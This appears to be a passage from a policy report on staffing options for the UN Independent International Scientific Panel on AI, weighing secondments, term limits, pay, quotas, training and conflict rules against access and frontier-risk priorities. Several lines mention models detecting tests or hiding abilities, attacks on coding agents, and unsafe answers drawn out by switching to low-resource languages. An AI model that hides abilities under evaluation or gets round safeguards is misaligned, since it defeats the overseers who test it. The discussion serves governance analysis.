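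That December the Secretary-General set out a phased plan in the United Nations' *Phasing out the use of gratis personnel in the Secretariat* (1997). The argument continued into 1998. According to the United Nations record, China complained that the staff loans upset the geographical balance, particularly in the peacekeeping department. A delegate quoted in the Group of 77's *G-77 seeks to phase out "gratis personnel" as soon as possible* said the Secretariat gave different totals at different times. The UN General Assembly later noted the Secretary-General's assurance that the UN would finish recruiting replacements by 28 February 1999, and asked for wide geographical recruitment to any new posts.

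The UN probably lost some expertise when it phased out the loans. In 2000 an expert panel on peacekeeping chaired by Lakhdar Brahimi counted only 32 military officers at headquarters planning for 27,000 troops in the field. Governments had also been slow to approve new posts, so the end of the loans was not the only reason for the shortage. Still, the episode suggests that a body that loses borrowed specialists may not get permanent ones to replace them.

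Both exceptions seem to cover a model tester, since the UN has few people with that skill and the Panel's mandate is new. The political objection would be harder to answer. Kenya was the only African founder of the network of testing institutes, and staff loans from the other founders would again give a few mostly rich governments a place inside the secretariat.

Most secondees to the European Commission behaved like its other officials, so the lender's choice of whom to send probably matters more than any disloyalty. The UN could reduce the problem by publishing the number of secondees from each country, limiting each lender to one secondee, and asking governments for money to hire testers through open recruitment. Hiring would be slower and would not give the UN direct contact with an institute. Whether seconded or hired, a few testers would move ODET's work towards frontier risk more quickly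 than any other option here.

### Limits on how long people stay

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) normally limits its staff to seven years. The body preparing for the nuclear test ban treaty has a similar limit, with exceptions for people whose expertise it cannot easily replace. Such limits prevent a permanent class of officials, spread jobs among member states and bring in people with current technical knowledge.

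Tenure limits cause problems when an organisation suddenly needs experienced staff. In 2013 the OPCW had to supervise the destruction of Syria's chemical weapons at short notice, and its Executive Council allowed it to rehire inspectors whose terms had recently ended. Staff also tend to object to limits because they have to start looking for other work well before they leave.

The right term limit for secretariat staff depends on how quickly their knowledge goes out of date. An office of 14 people with evenly spread starting dates would replace two people a year under a seven-year limit and nearly five under a three-year limit. Someone who last tested a frontier model in 2023 would know little about the agents of 2026, which is a reason for short terms. But short terms would do more damage to work on access to AI than to model testing, because an official who helps health ministries adopt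 AI needs contacts and local knowledge that take years to build.

Limiting how long staff can serve would not guarantee a fresh view of the problem. Nuclear inspectors kept checking only declared material after the people who had negotiated the original rules were gone, because new recruits learned the habit from colleagues. Short terms would also make each staff member's next employer more important. If that employer is likely to be a frontier laboratory, the office would need a waiting period before former staff could work on matters they had handled.

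### Editorial independence

The UN Development Programme has published the Human Development Report since 1990. A separate office writes it, and governments do not approve the text. The General Assembly has recognised the report as an independent intellectual exercise, though in 2002 it also asked that the report be prepared neutrally and in full consultation with member states.

Governments can still put pressure on such an office. The 1991 report included an index that scored countries on human freedom. Many developing countries objected, and the office soon abandoned the index.

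The 2025 report dealt mainly with the choices and opportunities AI could open up for people. This is close to the development-and-access framing, which one would expect from a development office's staff but also from its mandate. Editorial independence protects the priorities of whoever writes the report, so it favours access in an office of development economists and would favour frontier risk in an office of model testers.

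The UN Panel has already adopted part of the Human Development Report's model, since its three drafters answer to the experts on content. The Report's model protects staff authors from governments, while the Panel's rule is meant to protect expert authors from the staff's employers. The published rule does not cover the nine rapporteurs. The Panel could state that they also answer to the experts while working on its texts, which would take almost no effort and would not favour either framing.

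### Paying engineers more

The UN has a common salary scale for professional staff, based on the best-paid national civil service, in practice that of the United States. An engineer who tests AI agents therefore earns about as much as a political officer of the same grade and seniority. A separate technical track could offer an allowance, quicker hiring, and promotion that doesn't require managing people.

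Britain's AI Security Institute pays its technical staff an allowance on top of their civil-service salary. In its 2025 job adverts, the allowance roughly doubled basic pay at senior research grades. The IMF considers private-sector pay when it sets salaries. It can recruit highly trained economists, but many of them studied in similar departments. Higher pay would give an AI body a wider choice of candidates, but it would not ensure that the body hired people with varied experience.

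Paying some UN staff extra would likely draw objections. The American government wants the UN to cut thousands of positions, and colleagues doing other work would resent the difference in pay. Developing countries might also ask why the extra money was going mostly to people from a few rich countries.

Whatever the UN paid, a tester who left the British or American institute to work there would normally lose the chance to examine models before their release. The technical track would therefore be most useful if the UN first made an access agreement with an institute or a laboratory. Otherwise it might pay high salaries to specialists who could work only from published reports.

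The effect on the agenda would depend on what counts as technical. If the track covered only people who evaluate frontier models, it would favour frontier risk. If it also covered engineers who build data sets for neglected languages or check medical software in hospitals, it could serve both priorities.

### Regional quotas and training

The UN calculates a "desirable range" of professional posts for each member state from its membership, population and budget contributions. The ranges mainly cover posts in the regular budget, so they hardly affect an AI office with six such posts. The General Assembly's limit of two members of the same nationality applies to the Panel's 40 experts, not its staff. A nationality quota for the AI secretariat would also have to cover donor-funded posts and people on loan.

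Reserved places do not ensure that people can use them. Skea told Carbon Brief that about 60 countries miss every IPCC meeting. The next climate assessment has a more diverse group of authors than before, but Carbon Brief still counted 59 from the UK and 55 from the United States, more than from any other country.

Nationality may also affect how writers deal with governments. Crippa and Bayer (2026) found that writers of the latest IPCC summary on climate mitigation were more likely to accept comments from their own country's government. This is a correlation, and writers may understand their own government's points better, though the study also has experimental and qualitative evidence. A regional quota would spread such ties more evenly without removing them. These ties should matter less at the AI Panel because governments do not review its drafts.

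Training would do more for the agenda than a quota alone. The IPCC runs a scholarship programme and has early-career researchers assist its authors as chapter scientists. A similar programme for AI could send engineers from poorer countries to a testing institute for six months and then to a secretariat for a year. They would learn how to look for dangerous behaviour in AI systems and help the institute find where its tests fail in unfamiliar languages and hospitals.

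The resolution encourages donors to pay for travel by representatives of developing countries, but it does not mention training staff. Institutes might object to giving visitors access to sensitive tests, and laboratories might hire the best trainees. Some of the trainees would probably go home and work for their own governments, which would help those governments but leave the secretariat short of staff. Training serves both priorities better than most options, but it would take about two years to produce results.

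### Conflict rules and pooled money

A conflict-of-interest rule can exclude people with a financial stake without changing the assumptions of those who remain. The IPCC (2024) defines a conflict as a current interest that could significantly impair a person's objectivity or give someone an unfair advantage, and distinguishes it from bias, which is a strongly held point of view. A tester who thinks loss of control matters most, or a telecommunications official who traces every problem to a lack of connectivity, may be biased without having a conflict.

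The usual remedy for bias is a balanced team. Tucker and colleagues want one, along with stricter rules on interests, and they want the Panel to publish how much donors give and on what conditions. The resolution's rules on disclosing interests cover the experts and candidates but not the people who draft for them. A published declaration of interests from each rapporteur and staff member on loan would close that gap.

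A strict independence rule may exclude people with useful knowledge. Under European Union (2025) rules, members of the EU's scientific panel on AI should be independent of every AI provider. In its *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024), the Irish Council for Civil Liberties went further and argued that the panel should avoid even the appearance of a conflict of interest. Such strictness makes sense for experts who advise a regulator about particular companies. If the UN Panel applied the same rule to its experts and staff, it would lose some people who know the most advanced systems, and its work on frontier risk would probably suffer more than its work on access.

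The donors' interests are another problem. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported that the Panel has close ties to donors who financed AI companies it has assessed. These ties do not show that a donor changed a finding, but the Panel could hardly rebut that suspicion by pointing to a list of donors' names.

In a pooled fund, donors pay into one account and a board decides how to spend it. Suppose three donors each offer ODET $1 million, two for training and one for model testing. If each gift must be spent on its donor's purpose, training gets twice as much as testing even if nobody at the UN thinks that is the right balance. With a pooled fund, the board might still choose the same split, but it would have to defend the choice.

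Donors may give less to a pooled fund if they cannot point to a particular project. A board of donors could also reproduce the old priorities, so developing countries would need seats on it even if they paid nothing. Pooling would then make the balance between access and frontier risk a collective decision, which might well favour access given the votes in the General Assembly.

### The Oxford proposal for the Panel

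*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, combines several of these ideas. It responds to a draft resolution of March 2025 and proposes a committee of 15 to 20 experts and four working groups, each with another 15 to 20 specialists. The groups would cover capabilities and risks, impacts, accessibility, and the Sustainable Development Goals.

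An expert would chair each group, and an organisation would serve as vice-chair, providing staff and preserving knowledge from earlier reports. Morse and colleagues suggested ITU as vice-chair for the Sustainable Development Goals, UNESCO for impacts and the UN Development Programme for accessibility. Britain's AI Security Institute would be vice-chair for capabilities and risks on behalf of the other institutes. Morse and colleagues noted that experts might soon leave because of the workload, while an organisation would learn from each report.

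If the four groups had equal space, half of the report would be about access, a quarter about frontier risk and a quarter about broader impacts. The Panel's July 2026 findings were divided the same way, so the proposal would not have changed the balance of subjects much. It would have changed who wrote about risk, because a testing institute would have had a permanent role in one of the four groups.

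Morse and colleagues also gave governments a larger role than the Panel's founders eventually did. A council of 40 states would approve the annual report, but the experts' wording would stand unless a two-thirds majority of the council (27 votes) changed it.

The agenda-setter model shows how much room the two-thirds rule would leave the experts and their staff. Suppose the 40 governments' preferred agendas are spread evenly along the model's scale from 0 to 100, where higher numbers mean more work on frontier risk. Amending the draft takes 27 votes. If the draft is at 75, 30 governments want a lower number, so they can amend it. If it is at 60, 24 want a lower number and 16 a higher one, so neither side can. Any draft between about 33 and 67 would survive, which would leave the experts and their staff about a third of the scale, assuming that governments preferred an imperfect report to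 none. Under a simple majority, governments would pull the text to about 50.

Developing countries might have welcomed the council, but rich countries would have opposed it, as they opposed every other link between governments and the Panel. Many governments might also have asked why one British institute should help run the group on risk.

The proposal would have banned experts with current ties to industry or government from the main committee, but allowed up to three people with industry ties in each working group. It would also have let each group's chair choose the topics of special reports. A testing institute that supported the group on risk could then have suggested a brief on loss of control without that brief having to compete with one on children.

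The AI Policy Lab (2025), the Swedish group where Tucker and colleagues work, proposed a rival design with flexible working groups, rotating leadership, a small secretariat for coordination and communication, and a separate scientific board to review the work. The resolution that governments adopted is closer to this design because it lets the experts create their own groups. The resulting Panel is flexible but has to rebuild its staff support for each report.

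### Nine rapporteur places, filled in two ways

In July 2026, UNESCO, ITU and the UN human rights office supplied seven of the nine rapporteurs for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Suppose each of the three gives up one place for the next report, while the other six rapporteurs, the experts, the chairs and the deadline stay the same. The Panel has not published which rapporteur worked on which chapter, so the assignments below are assumptions.

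If the three places went to testers from safety institutes, the testers would most naturally work on the chapters about AI science, security, and governance. The Panel's July report mentioned in one line that evaluations suffer from saturated benchmarks (tests that models have outgrown), bias, and models that detect when they are being tested. A tester could explain which results can still be trusted, and would probably want a full page to do so.

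The security chapter covers cyberattacks, the alignment of AI systems with human goals and the environment in about three pages. The Panel cites a success rate of up to 84 per cent for attacks on widely used coding agents. Testers would want to say which attacks worked and whether simple defences stopped them. They might also propose a brief on non-state groups using AI to make biological weapons, a subject the Panel listed among its gaps in evidence. If the page limit stayed the same, coverage of the environment would probably shrink.

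In the other version, the rapporteur places go to specialists from low-income countries who can test models. The Panel has members from Burkina Faso, Ethiopia and Uganda, so its experts should know where to find them. These rapporteurs would probably work on the chapters about uses of AI, culture and child safety, and governance.

The chapter on uses describes a health assistant that was 93 per cent accurate when first assessing patients, against 85 per cent for a comparable foreign product. Somebody who had tested software in a district hospital would ask what happened in the other 7 per cent of cases, and whether a nurse would have noticed the mistakes. The same person could turn the culture chapter's examples of bad Tigrinya translation into a method for finding such errors in other languages.

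Their work would also inform the security chapter. Models give unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data, so someone may be able to get dangerous instructions by switching language. A tester who speaks one of those languages could test for this. A tester in London who doesn't might have to rely on machine translation, which also tends to be weaker in those languages.

| Part of the Panel's work | Three rapporteurs from safety institutes | Three testers from low-income countries |
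|---|---|---|
| Chapter on AI science | Which evaluations to trust, and how models may hide abilities | Little change |
| Chapter on uses of AI | Little change | Error rates in ordinary clinics and schools |
| Chapter on security and the environment | More on cyberattacks and loss of control, probably less on the environment | Safeguards that fail in neglected languages |
| Chapter on culture and child safety | Fewer staff who know the subject | A method for testing translation and cultural errors |
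| Chapter on governance | Thresholds, incident reports and independent tests | Checks a ministry should make before using a system |
| Likely proposals for briefs | Biological misuse, concealed behaviour | Medical chatbots, downloadable models with safeguards removed |

The two versions overlap most in the governance chapter. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote in July that evaluators must examine the whole deployed system, including its tools, surroundings and users. In September, according to the Panel, a member who works on AI engineering called for assurance that covers "both the AI itself and the system around it". Testers from safety institutes know more about the model, while testers from hospitals or ministries know more about the surroundings, so together they could write a better chapter than either group alone.

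Neither change would be decisive, because the experts would still vote on the text and three of the 12 people who draft or record discussions would not control the other nine. The Panel also wrote its brief on loss of control after a report for which no safety institute supplied staff. Testers might therefore affect how deeply the Panel covers frontier risk more than whether it covers the subject. Testers from low-income countries might have more effect on which topics it covers, because few of the people who now propose topics have tested AI in poor hospitals.

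### Which choices compete

The two framings conflict when the number of places is fixed. If a safety institute gets one of the nine rapporteur places, a specialist from a poor country cannot have it. Choosing a single host for a support unit creates the same conflict, as does a technical pay scale that covers only frontier testing. A donor could avoid the conflict by paying for three more places, provided the UN advertised them openly and the other work kept its staff.

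Rules that make influence visible, such as published declarations and a clear reporting line for rapporteurs, should help both sides. Training testers from poorer countries should also help both, because the same person can look for dangerous behaviour and judge whether a system works in a clinic. Pooled money would help whichever side persuaded the board, but the two sides would at least have to argue openly for it.

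The options that serve both are slow. An institute could lend a tester by February 2027, in time to work on the Panel's May report, while a training scheme that began then would produce its first experienced staff in 2028 or 2029. Someone who expects AI systems to match the best researchers by 2028 or 2029 would take the loan now and accept the imbalance. Someone who doubts that forecast, or doubts that the UN can influence frontier laboratories at all, has good reason to start with the training. The UN could do both if the loans had a fixed end date and each lending institute agreed to train a specialist from a country without one.
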